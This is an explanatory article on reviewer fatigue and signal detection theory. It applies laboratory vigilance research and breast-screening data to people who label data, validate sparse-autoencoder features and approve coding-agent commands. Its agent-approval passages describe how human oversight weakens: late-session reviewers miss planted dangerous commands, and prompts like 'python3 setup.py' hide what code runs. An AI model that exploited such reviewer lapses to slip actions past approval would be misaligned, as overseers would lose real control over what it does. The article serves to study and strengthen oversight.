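# Fatigue in the people who check AI systems: how sustained inspection biases feature validation and oversight

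## What human checkers of AI look for and how their errors are counted

People check AI systems by labeling the examples a model learns from, judging whether researchers have correctly described some part of a model's inner workings, and approving or refusing the steps proposed by an AI agent (a model that runs commands and edits files on a user's behalf). The work is repetitive and can go on for hours. Psychologists have studied such work since the Second World War, when, as *An adjustable wave model for attention restoration* recounts, radar and sonar operators could get worse at detecting enemy craft within a half-hour watch. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. It is associated with time on task, which is how long someone has worked, or how many items they have seen, since their last break. Whether a checker's five-hundredth verdict is as good as the fiftieth depends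 on what the checker is looking for and which errors one counts.

### Labels, explanations and approvals

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. A typical hard item is an ironic political remark, which could be read as stating a fact (neutral) or passing a judgement (negative). Pairs of students split between neutral and negative 1,448 times, more than three times as often as between any other two labels.

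People also judge explanations of what happens inside a model. When a language model processes text, each word produces a long list of numbers inside the network. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each list as a sum of a few patterns, called features, drawn from a stock that can run to a million. A feature "activates" on a piece of text when that text's sum includes it. Features come without names, so researchers read the passages on which a feature activates most strongly and write down what those passages have in common. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) describes a feature that activated on a passage about an expensive Densuke watermelon and on another about Oklahoma's state vegetable, which is the watermelon.

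A human checker then tests whether the written explanation is any good. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), the annotator reads an explanation and two texts of similar meaning, only one of which activates the feature, and has to pick the one that does. For the watermelon feature, the text that doesn't activate it might be about cantaloupes. In other studies, the annotator sees one text at a time and predicts, yes or no, whether it activates the feature. Each of the three annotators in *C²R* (2026) made 450 such predictions.

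Many software developers now do inspection work without thinking of it that way, when a coding agent asks for permission before running a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to approve "python3 setup.py". The line looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run any code in the script, which the prompt does not show. Some misses therefore have nothing to do with attention, because even a well-rested reviewer would approve the same line.

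Counting errors requires first defining the target, which is what the checker is supposed to catch. In approval, the target is a dangerous command, and the checker reports it by refusing it. In the yes-or-no version of explanation checking, the target is a text that activates the feature. Labelling with five labels fits this scheme less neatly, and the usual solution is to consider one boundary at a time, for example by treating negative tweets as targets and neutral ones as non-targets.

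### Hits, false alarms and the two numbers behind them

The hit rate, H, is the share of targets that a checker reports. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of non-targets that the checker reports. Both are needed to judge a checker, because a reviewer who refuses every command has a hit rate of 100% but also a false-alarm rate of 100%.

Signal detection theory converts these two rates into one measure of how well the checker can tell targets from non-targets and another of how ready they are to report a target. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard method. Each item gives the checker some amount of evidence, for instance how suspicious a command looks. Targets produce more evidence on average, but the amounts vary, so targets and non-targets are modelled as two overlapping bell curves, with the target curve further to the right.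 The checker reports every item whose evidence exceeds a cut-off. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The threshold, c, is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between those centres. A positive c means that the checker needs a good deal of evidence before reporting an item.

Nobody can see the curves, but the two rates are enough to recover both distances:

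d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z(p) gives the point on a standard bell curve that has a proportion p of the area under it to its left. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. In Excel the function is NORMSINV.

The formulas follow from the positions of the two curves and the cut-off. If the non-target curve is centred at 0, the target curve at d′, and the cut-off is at k, then the share of non-targets beyond the cut-off gives z(F) = −k, and the share of targets beyond it gives z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) gives d′. Adding them and multiplying by −½ gives k − d′/2, the distance of the cut-off past the midpoint between the two centres.

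Now take a reviewer whose rates change between the start and the end of a session (the figures are invented).

| | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.84 | −1.64 | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| Late | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.52 | −1.88 | 2.41 | 0.68 |

Late in the session, the reviewer misses 30% of targets, up from 20%, but still tells targets from non-targets almost as well as before. The reviewer's threshold for flagging an item has risen. Overall accuracy does not reveal this change. Suppose that each part of the session holds 1,000 items, 100 of them targets. The reviewer makes 65 errors early on (20 misses and 45 false alarms) and 57 late in the session (30 misses and 27 false alarms). A supervisor who tracks the percentage correct would see it rise from 93.5 to 94.3 and conclude that the reviewer was improving.

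A second reviewer's hit rate also drops from 0.80 to 0.70, but this reviewer's threshold stays at 0.40. The false-alarm rate must therefore have risen to about 0.09, and d′ has fallen to 1.85. The two reviewers need different help, but they can't be told apart by their hit rates alone. Factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual reason is a changed threshold, and that the remedies industry adopted on that basis would fail if inspectors had instead become worse at telling faulty items from good ones.

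These measures have weaknesses, most of which affect checks of AI. d′ is independent of the threshold only if both curves are normal and equally wide. Unequal curves alone could produce a gap as small as the one between 2.49 and 2.41. Yes-or-no answers can't be used to test this assumption, but graded answers can, because each step on the scale gives its own pair of rates. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), the five medical experts used a four-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely yes" to predict whether a unit in a medical search model would activate on a passage.

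d′ is hard to estimate when false alarms are scarce. Those experts' averaged answers caught 12 of 15 activating passages and raised no false alarms on the other 15, so H is 0.80 and F is 0. Because z(0) is minus infinity, the formula gives no finite d′. A common correction adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to the numbers of targets and non-targets, which here makes d′ about 2.64. That estimate is still uncertain, because zero false alarms in 15 is compatible with a true rate as high as 18%, which would make d′ about 1.75.

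*Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) describes a worse problem for anyone studying decline over time. Hits can drop because people raise their threshold for reporting an error or because they become less able to recognize one. The false-alarm rate distinguishes these causes, since it falls in the first case and rises in the second. But if the rate starts near zero, it can't fall much further, so a drop in hits could mean either. Classic laboratory tasks have this flaw, and Skinner and Giesbrecht want tasks that provoke more false alarms.

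Another way to avoid the problem is to have annotators choose which of two texts activates a feature, as in *SAEExplainer*. Their threshold then doesn't affect the score, provided they don't favour the text on the left or the right. Annotators there averaged 43.67 correct out of 50 with the best explanations, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.6. This format is suited to testing whether fatigue reduces people's ability to discriminate. It can't show how many bad commands a reviewer will let through, because commands arrive one at a time and whether the reviewer approves each one depends on their threshold.

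### Five reasons for a late miss

A reviewer who misses a target in the third hour may be tired, but there are at least four other explanations, and each calls for a different change to the work. These explanations overlap, since a shifted threshold is partly a description of the error rates, and rare targets or habituation can cause the shift. Still, each would produce an observation that the others would not easily produce.

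| Cause | Typical error rates | Observation that would single it out |
|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | Hits fall, false alarms hold or rise, d′ falls | d′ recovers after rest, with the same kind of items |
| Shifted threshold | Hits and false alarms fall together, d′ holds | New instructions or rewards move both rates back, without rest |
| Rarity of targets | As for a shifted threshold | More frequent targets restore hits at the same time on task |
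| Habituation | Hits fall on items that look like their predecessors | A change in the items' appearance restores scrutiny, without rest |
| Drift | Labels move, in either direction | Hidden repeats get a different label, even from a rested checker |

Rest is the natural test for tiredness, and researchers have long used it. *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the subject, describes an experiment in which people responded more slowly to targets over a watch of 40 to 50 minutes, but improved after an interruption at 40 minutes. A failure to recover is harder to interpret. In *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*, participants worked for three ten-minute blocks, took a break and then worked for a fourth. Their discrimination in the fourth block was still worse than in the first, and not reliably better than in the third. The break may have been too short, or something besides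 tiredness may have lowered their performance, and the design doesn't let us tell which.

Experienced professionals' thresholds can shift too. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* found no significant vigilance decrement over a session and attributes the changes it did find to a threshold shift.

Rarity has the most laboratory evidence. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched images for a target that appeared either in about half of the images or in far fewer, mostly 2 to 5%. Scarce targets raised the threshold for reporting a target by 1.80 standard deviations on average, while the change in discrimination was small (0.13) and not statistically significant. The smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so 1.80 is probably too high, but there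 is little doubt that the threshold rises. The shift was also larger when people learned after every item whether they had been right.

The rarity of targets may explain a difference between early and late work even if the share of targets stays constant. A reviewer who arrives expecting trouble and sees 200 harmless commands learns how rare targets are, and their threshold for flagging a command may rise as a result. To separate this effect from fatigue, researchers have to vary the share of targets while holding time on task fixed. The share can also fall because an agent improves. Its dangerous proposals then become rarer, and reviewers may miss a larger fraction of those that remain.

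*Habituation to pain* quotes a 2009 definition of habituation as a decline in response to a repeated stimulus that does not come from fatigue of the senses or muscles. Habituated responses also recover with time, so a change of stimulus, rather than a rest, distinguishes habituation from fatigue. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* describes rats that worked to switch on a light at the front of their chamber and gradually stopped. After half an hour the experimenters moved the light to the rear, and the rats responded more than they had at baseline, which tired animals would not have done.

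Similarly, in a three-week field experiment reported in *Tuning out security warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) found that computer users heeded permission warnings less and less. The decline was much slower among users whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

Outside an experiment, comparing two kinds of item can show whether a change in reviewers' behaviour is specific to one of them. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the earlier and later halves of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and reviewers left fewer comments on the code. In the same projects, approval of human-written code fell over the same months. General tiredness or leniency should have raised both rates, so the difference points towards either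 habituation or trust that the agents had earned by writing better code. Yu and colleagues could not tell which, because they had no direct measure of code quality. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) likewise offers habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, as well as growing trust, as possible explanations for repeated approvals of agent actions.

Drift happens over a longer period. An annotator who marks ironic complaints as negative in the first week and as neutral in the fourth has changed the rule, and rest will not reverse the change. Researchers can detect it by showing the annotator some first-week tweets again without saying so. Comparing annotators with one another is a poorer test because a fall in agreement doesn't show who changed their rule, and agreement doesn't fall if everyone changes it in the same way.

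### Why nobody notices

All of these tests require a known right answer, or at least an earlier answer, for some of the items. Ordinary checking seldom provides one. For sentiment labels, the only answer key is what other annotators chose. People notice that a reviewer approved a dangerous command only if it does visible damage. A refused command never runs, so its effects can't show whether the reviewer was right to refuse it.

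Errors are easier to identify when people check explanations, because anyone can run the network and see whether the feature activates. But a wrong prediction may still not be the rater's fault. Tian and colleagues found features that seemed to have clear meanings but did not activate on many texts that fitted those meanings. To check that their raters were paying attention, they planted 24 texts that did activate the feature and 16 written for some other feature among the 102 items. The raters judged 23 of the 24 to be closely related to the feature's examples or indistinguishable from them, and none of the 16.

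When researchers have an answer key, they usually pool the results over the whole job. *C²R* reports a 97.3% match between its human annotators and a language model doing the same task. That figure would be the same whether the mismatches were spread evenly or all fell in the last hundred predictions. Labelling projects do this too. Abdulmumin and colleagues note that creators of African-language datasets typically publish one overall figure for agreement. Their own overall figure was 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, which by convention counts as "excellent", but agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh.

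Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid testers of the company's coding agent. Partway through the session, each tester saw one permission prompt for a planted, clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts, so the overall rate depends heavily on how long the sessions were.

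Even with this answer key, the cause of the decline is unclear, because Anthropic does not report how often the same testers refused harmless prompts. Claude Code's users in general refuse 3% of prompts, nearly all of them presumably harmless. Suppose the testers began by refusing harmless prompts at that rate. If the rate stayed at 3%, their d′ fell from about 0.93 to 0.24, and they had almost lost the ability to tell a dangerous command from a safe one. If the rate dropped to 0.5%, their d′ did not change, and they had only become more reluctant to refuse.

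## Why detection falls during long watches in the laboratory

Anthropic's test didn't establish whether late misses came from poorer discrimination or a higher threshold for reporting a target. Psychologists have argued over the same question since the early 1960s. Their experiments indicate the kinds of work in which performance declines and what a researcher has to measure to find out why, but they can't answer the question for AI agents.

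### From radar watches to the clock test

During the Second World War, aircraft of the Royal Air Force's Coastal Command hunted German submarines by radar. Operators watched a screen for a small "blip" in stretches that averaged well over an hour. Early in 1944 the Command's operational research section, scientists who analysed its flying records, studied whether these watches were too long. Nobody knew how many submarines the operators had missed, so the scientists used reported contacts. If efficiency stayed constant, the share of contacts made after, say, 70 minutes should be proportional to the share of watches that lasted that long. According to the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), efficiency peaked after about a quarter of an hour, dropped quickly and remained low after about 40 minutes.

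The section and psychologists in Cambridge, who had studied the problem independently, both advised that no watch should exceed half an hour. Coastal Command settled on changing operators every 45 minutes. A company could analyse its log of refused agent commands in the same way, without planting test items. The analysis would have the same weakness, because a count of reports doesn't separate hits from false alarms.

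In 1943, the air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the missed submarines (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). Mackworth imitated the radar watch in a laboratory. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) describes the apparatus, a six-inch pointer that moved around a plain white surface in equal steps, one per second. The pointer skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in a hundred movements, and the participant had to report each skip.

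Participants who watched the pointer for two hours without a break missed many more skips after the first half-hour, and their performance stayed low. Shalev calls the decline drastic, but *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the National Academies' review of monitoring research for the US Army's tank crews, puts it at about 10% after 30 minutes, with a more gradual decline afterwards. Participants who took a half-hour break after the first 30 minutes recovered completely.

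Mackworth also had some people wait for a telephone message while they watched. The message came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder, and their detection rose sharply. A simple loss of mental energy does not readily explain this, because the call gave them little rest. However, warning people to be on high alert while a simulated aircraft crossed a "danger zone" made no difference.

Later experiments produced a similar curve. The decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15. This curve is a group average, and Hemmerich and colleagues point out that individuals' results rarely follow it closely, so half an hour is a poor guide to when a particular reviewer will start missing things.

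### Which tasks decline

Pace probably matters most. When items arrive faster, people miss more targets and their performance declines more steeply, even if the share of targets stays the same. Irregular timing also worsens performance, because people who can't predict when the next item will arrive have to keep looking instead of resting between items. The National Academies also report that faint or brief targets are harder to detect, and that longer exposure helps up to about four seconds. Letting people control the pace can improve their performance.

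It also matters whether the checker has to compare each item with something remembered. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1979 experiment in which Raja Parasuraman tested this. In one task, listeners heard bursts of noise and had to detect any that contained a tone, which they could do without remembering earlier sounds. In the other, they heard tones and had to detect any that were slightly louder than usual, so they had to remember the usual loudness. Sounds came either 15 or 30 times a minute. Hits and false alarms fell in all four combinations of task and pace, which suggests that listeners' threshold for reporting a target rose in each. Discrimination fell only when listeners had to compare from memory at the faster pace.

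Detection can fall quickly in tasks that combine these difficulties. Skinner and Giesbrecht describe a task in which non-target images in a stream appear for 0.8 seconds each and targets for 1.12 seconds. Detection falls within three minutes.

In 1995 See, Howe, Warm and Dember combined the results of 42 studies, published between 1980 and 1992, that measured discrimination over a watch. They divided the change between the first and last periods by a measure of the random variation in people's scores over time. This measure normally excludes stable differences between people, so the results tend to be larger than ordinary standardized differences, and they are not changes in d′ itself. Discrimination clearly fell, with an average standardized loss of 0.71 across 138 experimental conditions. The breakdown below, which *The vigilance decrement* reproduces, covers 136 of those conditions.

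| Comparison | Pace | Material | Conditions | Fall in discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the item | Slow | Sensory | 7 | 0.91 |
| Within the item | Slow | Symbols | 1 | 0.00 |
| Within the item | Fast | Sensory | 30 | 0.74 |
| Within the item | Fast | Symbols | 30 | 0.47 |
| From memory | Slow | Sensory | 15 | 0.38 |
| From memory | Slow | Symbols | 3 | 0.78 |
| From memory | Fast | Sensory | 45 | 0.72 |
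| From memory | Fast | Symbols | 5 | 0.76 |

"Sensory" targets differ physically from other items, for example in brightness, while "symbols" are characters such as letters and numbers. See and colleagues concluded that people lose discrimination in many more situations than Parasuraman's combination of memory and speed. The table supports this conclusion, though several rows contain too few conditions to provide strong evidence.

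The effect of pace also depended on the task. In a statistical model of the same results, the predicted loss for symbols compared within the item rose from almost nothing at the slowest pace to 0.5 at the fastest. For sensory comparisons from memory, it rose to 1.0. In the other two combinations, a faster pace slightly reduced the predicted loss. Slowing the work down is therefore reasonable advice for some tasks, but not for all.

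Detection also doesn't always fall faster when the work is more complicated. When people monitored three displays at once, their detection fell from the first signal onward. In other experiments, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed plenty of targets throughout. Practice may explain some of the disagreement. Fisk and Schneider found in 1981 that people showed no decline if they had practised over several hundred trials, until detection became automatic. Judging an unfamiliar shell command is unlikely to become automatic in the same way, so people who check AI systems may benefit less from practice.

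### What happens to the watcher

According to the resource-depletion theory, watching is hard work that uses up limited mental resources faster than people can replenish them, and lapses follow. Supporters cite experiments in which detection declined faster when tasks were harder or people had lost sleep. People also rate vigilance tasks as more demanding than mental arithmetic, and their reports of fatigue rose by 120% in one 40-minute watch. However, these resources are hard to measure independently of the performance they are meant to explain. Some researchers have proposed that the resource is the brain's supply of glucose, but Hemmerich and colleagues consider the evidence insufficient.

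Underload theorists argue almost the opposite, that the work is so monotonous that people withdraw their attention and their minds wander. People do report more unrelated thoughts as a watch goes on, and more varied or engaging tasks have improved performance. An experiment with three levels of mental load seemed to reconcile the two views, because performance declined under low and high load but not under moderate load. Researchers have not always been able to replicate this result.

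Some more recent theories do not assume that capacity shrinks. On the resource-control account, capacity stays constant and mind-wandering is the mind's default state, but people become less able to keep their attention on the task. Opportunity-cost theorists think that people unconsciously weigh the value of carrying on against the value of doing something else. Mackworth's phone call fits this second view well, since encouragement could make the task seem more worthwhile without restoring energy.

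Rann and Almor (2025), in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, tried to compare these theories. Across two experiments, 123 people looked for targets while doing a simulated driving task for about 12 minutes. Overload should hurt performance most when targets come quickly, and underload when they come slowly. If people are shifting effort to whatever seems more worthwhile, one task might improve while the other gets worse. The results gave some support to all three theories, and Rann and Almor favour a combination. They may well be right, but a result that fits every theory doesn't help much in choosing a remedy. Rann and Almor also note that practice can hide a decline, because people may be learning the task while their attention gets worse.

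Depletion and boredom are proposed causes of the decline, but they don't explain what goes wrong when someone misses a target. Poorer discrimination is one possible explanation, and there are two others.

One is a lapse, in which the watcher stops taking in the display at all. Jerison and Pickett proposed in 1963 that watchers repeatedly decide whether to attend. A lapse is easy to mistake for other changes. Suppose the reviewer from the earlier example, who starts with a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, begins letting one item in eight through without looking. Their hit rate drops to 0.70 and their false-alarm rate to about 0.044. The calculated d′ falls from 2.49 to 2.23, and the calculated threshold rises from 0.40 to 0.59. The reviewer would appear to have become less discriminating and more cautious, even though they judge every item they look at exactly as before.

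The other possible explanation is that people raise their threshold for reporting a target. Donald Broadbent argued for this in 1961. In 1978 Craig analysed 30 published studies and found strong support for the idea that people begin a watch expecting more targets than appear, then adjust. If so, much of the decline would be a response to the target rate and could happen without fatigue.

Peter Hancock raises a more radical objection. He thinks the decrement arises largely from forcing people to keep a pointless watch. Laboratory participants can't choose their pace, and nothing happens if they miss a target. People reading mammograms, for whom a miss matters a great deal, have not always shown the decline. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that drivers of automated cars and people doing surveillance work also get worse over time. The effect therefore isn't confined to the laboratory, although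 its size there may not predict its size elsewhere.

### How a threshold shift can pass for lost discrimination

In 2016 Thomson, Besner and Smilek challenged the evidence that observers become worse at telling signals from non-signals during a watch. They argued that in many modern vigilance tasks, false alarms start so close to zero that a higher threshold for reporting a signal can reduce only the hits. The standard calculation then gives a lower d′ even if discrimination hasn't changed.

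An invented example shows how large the error can be. A watcher's true d′ is 4.5 throughout a session, but their threshold rises by half a standard deviation from the first half to the second. Each half contains 1,000 items, 100 of them targets. The bell curves predict about 84 hits in the first half and 69 in the second, but only 0.2 and 0.03 false alarms. The watcher will probably make no false alarms in either half, so the researcher has to apply the usual correction for zero counts.

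| | Hits (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) | True d′ | Measured d′ | True c | Measured c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 84 | 0 | 4.50 | 4.24 | 1.25 | 1.14 |
| Second half | 69 | 0 | 4.50 | 3.75 | 1.75 | 1.39 |

Measured discrimination falls by 0.49, although true discrimination hasn't changed, and the measured threshold rises by only half as much as the true threshold. If the task were harder, with a true d′ of 2, the same shift would reduce false alarms from 143 to 60, and the calculation would correctly give a d′ of about 2.0 in both halves.

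Thomson and colleagues tested their argument by making false alarms more likely. Participants watched a series of words and responded to any that named a four-legged creature. For one group, all the other words named everyday objects. For a second group, the other words included "lures", which named creatures without four legs and appeared as often as the targets. When the researchers analysed all the words, both groups seemed to lose discrimination and raise their thresholds. When they compared only targets with lures, the threshold still rose, but discrimination no longer fell.

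This is good evidence that the artefact occurs, at least in a word task, but it doesn't show that every earlier finding was an artefact. In 1963 J. F. Mackworth and Taylor had people watch for brief pauses in a moving clock hand, and found that d′ fell even though most versions of the task produced a substantial number of false alarms. They also reported a fall with forced-choice answers, where the threshold for reporting a target shouldn't matter.

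Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017), in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings Discussed in Thomson*, accused Thomson and colleagues of misinterpreting earlier research and neglecting important parts of it. *The vigilance decrement* supports the criticism about neglect but notes that the original argument was explicitly about "modern" tasks. The critics then ran the word task themselves with 130 people in a laboratory. *Can vigilance tasks be administered online* (2019) reports that they partially replicated the original results, provided they used corrected measures or measures that don't assume the data follow a bell curve. This partial replication counts in the finding's favour because it came from people who had rejected the argument.

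Changing the measure does not always help. In simulations by McCarley, Yamani and Gyles, a popular alternative to d′ called A′ fell whenever the threshold moved away from neutral, even though discrimination stayed the same. Researchers can do better by varying how obvious the targets are and plotting how often people report them at each level. A higher threshold shifts this curve sideways, because people need a stronger signal before they respond. Poorer discrimination makes the curve less steep. Lapses lower its top, because people sometimes miss even the most obvious targets.

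McCarley and Yamani used this method in 2021 and found all three changes. Other researchers applied it to a larger set of results and found that lapses better explained the apparent loss of discrimination. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* describes a further test with 356 people, who judged whether two small dots were more than a certain distance apart. The dots appeared 40 times a minute amid moving visual noise, conditions chosen to encourage a loss of discrimination. The results were strong evidence for a higher threshold and more lapses, and strong evidence against a loss of discrimination. A reanalysis traced the apparent loss in an earlier study to a badly specified statistical model.

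The two 2025 reviews differ mainly in emphasis. Hemmerich and colleagues stress that the later curve-fitting studies found only threshold shifts and lapses to be reliable contributors. *The vigilance decrement* calls it unwarranted to rule out lost discrimination in every task, and recommends repeating the work of See and colleagues with methods that avoid the artefact. Given the newer evidence, a higher threshold and lapses are the better first guesses when hits fall. The 1995 effect sizes are still useful for identifying tasks in which performance deteriorates, but nobody knows how much of each figure reflects a real loss of discrimination.

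### Applying this to AI checking

None of these experiments involved people checking AI systems, so the answers below are inferences from the properties of that work. Most checking is slower than the laboratory tasks. Parasuraman's fast category began at one item every 2.5 seconds, and few people could read and label tweets that quickly for long. The text also usually stays on the screen. Both differences make a rapid loss of discrimination less likely but do little to prevent a threshold shift.

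Lapses also have different consequences when people review AI agents. A participant who stopped watching Mackworth's clock made no response, but an AI agent waits for an answer, so an inattentive reviewer who wants to get on with their work will probably press "approve".

| Question to ask | Labelling | Feature rating | Action approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does someone or something else set the pace? | Usually not, but quotas or pay per item may have that effect | Only if there is a time limit | Partly: the agent decides when to ask, but waits for the answer |
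| Must the checker compare from memory? | Yes, if the guidelines are out of sight | Not much, if the explanation stays beside the text | Often: the reviewer has to remember the task and the agent's earlier steps |
| Is the evidence brief or hard to see? | Rarely brief, but irony is easy to miss | Rarely brief, but one word may decide the answer | The dangerous part may be buried in a long command or absent from the prompt |
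| What does a lapse look like? | A careless or habitual label | A guess | An approval |
| Are there enough false alarms to tell a threshold shift from lost discrimination? | Often, at an ambiguous boundary between labels | Yes, if some non-activating texts closely resemble activating ones | Probably not, unless the test includes harmless commands that look dangerous |

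## Setting session length and breaks from the evidence of breast screening

Regulators have based working rules on laboratory findings about half-hour watches. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* reports that European law limits airport staff to 20 or 30 minutes of viewing baggage X-rays at a time, and that English guidance on cervical screening calls for a break every 10 to 15 minutes. Breast screening is the best available test of whether companies that employ people to check AI systems should copy these limits. The work is repetitive, the targets are rare, a computer logs the time of every decision, and cancer registries later reveal many of the cancers that screening missed.

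In England, two specialists, called readers, separately examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide whether to recall her for further tests. They work in batches, and each batch is usually one day's mammograms from one machine. A woman with cancer is a target here, and recalling a woman without cancer is a false alarm.

### A trial that reversed the reading order

If both readers tire as they go through a batch in the same order, the women at the end are checked by two tired readers. Reversing the order for the second reader would make this less likely, so the pair ought to find more cancers. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised trial of this idea, called CO-OPS, which ran for a year at each of 46 English screening centres. Software randomly assigned about 37,700 batches to be read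 in the same order or in reverse order by the second reader. A typical batch held 35 women, and readers need 20 to 30 minutes for a batch of 40.

| Outcome | Same order (597,505 women) | Opposite order (596,642 women) | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer detected | 0.87% | 0.88% | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.04) |
| Woman recalled | 4.17% | 4.14% | −0.03 (−0.10 to 0.04) |
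| Readers disagreed | 3.48% | 3.43% | −0.05 (−0.11 to 0.02) |

Reversing the order made no detectable difference. The trial had some practical faults. Readers didn't follow the assigned order for 13% of the women in the opposite-order group, and at 30 of the centres the second reader could look up the first reader's decision. This access probably doesn't explain the result, because detection was also the same in both groups at the 16 centres that hid the first decision.

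A bigger problem is that reversing the order is a very weak test of whether individual readers get worse. Suppose each reader's hit rate falls steadily from 90% at the start of a batch to 80% at the end, the two readers' misses are otherwise unrelated, and the pair finds any cancer that either of them reports. They would find 97.67% of cancers if they read in the same order and 97.83% if they read in opposite orders. In general, if the hit rate falls steadily by δ over the batch, reversal adds only δ²/6 to the share of cancers found.

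About 10 in every 1,000 women in the trial had a cancer that screening found or doctors diagnosed within the next three years. If hit rates fell by 10 points, readers would therefore have detected about 10 extra cancers in the opposite-order group, on top of more than 5,200. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a difference of about 300. On the same assumptions, each reader's hit rate would have to fall by about 55 points within half an hour to produce a difference that large.

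Comparing the trial's two groups can miss large changes in how individual readers behave. First readers recalled 6.4% of the women at the start of a batch but 4.6% of those in fortieth place, yet the reading order had no clear effect on overall recalls or disagreements.

Comparing early and late positions directly is more informative. The odds that a first reader detected a cancer at position 40 were 0.987 times the odds at position 1 (95% confidence interval 0.929 to 1.048). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and for rare events they nearly equal the rate. Detection therefore changed little in the first half-hour, when most of the decline in laboratory watches occurs.

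### Two hundred mammograms without a break

Readers often went straight from one batch to the next. For the 2024 analysis, many of the same researchers joined these batches into longer sessions and counted any gap of 20 minutes between decisions as a break. Of the 1,069,566 women in their data, screening had found cancer in 8,761, and another 2,046 were diagnosed with cancer within three years of a clear result.

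Detection did not change significantly over a session of 200 women, which took most readers more than two hours. Recalls fell from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.99% by the fortieth woman, 3.69% by the hundredth and 3.24% by the two-hundredth. Readers also sped up, from a mean of 73.7 seconds per woman to 55.1. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between the highest and lowest of these rates would be 28,400 recalls.

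Breaks partly reversed these changes. The recall rate started at about 5% after at least eight hours away from reading, compared with 4.7% when the researchers included every break of 20 minutes or more. Readers were also more reluctant to recall women after a break of less than an hour than after one of more than 12 hours. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012), a smaller study of seven readers at one centre, had already reported a similar pattern, with more frequent recalls in the first ten cases after a break of over an hour than in the next ten.

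The fall in recalls persisted when the researchers checked for causes other than the readers' state of mind. In the reversed batches, the women at the front for one reader were at the back for the other. Recalls and reading times fell in both directions, so the fall in recalls was probably not due to more suspicious-looking women at the front of a batch. The falls also remained when the researchers analysed only sessions that reached a given length. They did this because quick readers who recalled few women might have worked the longest sessions and so supplied most of the late readings. Readers sometimes changed the order themselves, for instance by putting off a difficult case, but including or excluding those cases did not change the conclusions.

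The researchers' explanation is that two thresholds shift during a session. One determines how long a reader searches before giving up, and the other how suspicious an area has to look before the reader recalls the woman. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had proposed this model to explain why people miss rare targets. As a session goes on, readers would stop searching sooner and demand stronger evidence. This need not mean many more missed cancers if readers start out by recalling women with even the faintest signs, because a higher threshold then mostly reduces recalls of healthy women. Experts can also learn a good deal from an image in the first quarter-second, so a shorter search may make little difference.

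The paper calls the result an improvement in accuracy, but overall accuracy can rise even when readers miss more cancers, as it did for the hypothetical reviewer whose threshold went up.

### How large a loss the data allow

A change that isn't statistically significant can still be large enough to matter. In the 2024 model, each additional five women since the last break multiplied the odds of detecting a cancer by 0.998 (confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 women, which is 40 such steps, the odds would be multiplied by about 0.92 (0.79 to 1.03).

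| | Five more women | 100 more women | 200 more women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | 0.994 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Central estimate | 0.998 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Upper limit | 1.0008 | 1.02 | 1.03 |

The central estimate is that the odds of detection fall by 8% by the end of a 200-woman session, but the change could be anywhere from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of 3%. Because the paper rounds the ratio to three decimal places, the central estimate itself could be a fall of anywhere between 6% and 10%. The paper therefore found no significant decrement, but it did not show that there was none.

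An ordinary threshold shift would produce a loss of about this size. After subtracting detected cancers, the fall in recalls implies that the false-alarm rate dropped from roughly 3.9% to 2.5%. If a reader starts with a hit rate of 80%, and the threshold rises enough to cause that drop while discrimination stays constant, the hit rate calculated from the formulas for d′ and c is 74% by the end, a relative fall of 7 or 8%. The English data are consistent with both this loss and the researchers' more favourable account, in which the higher threshold makes readers miss almost no additional cancers.

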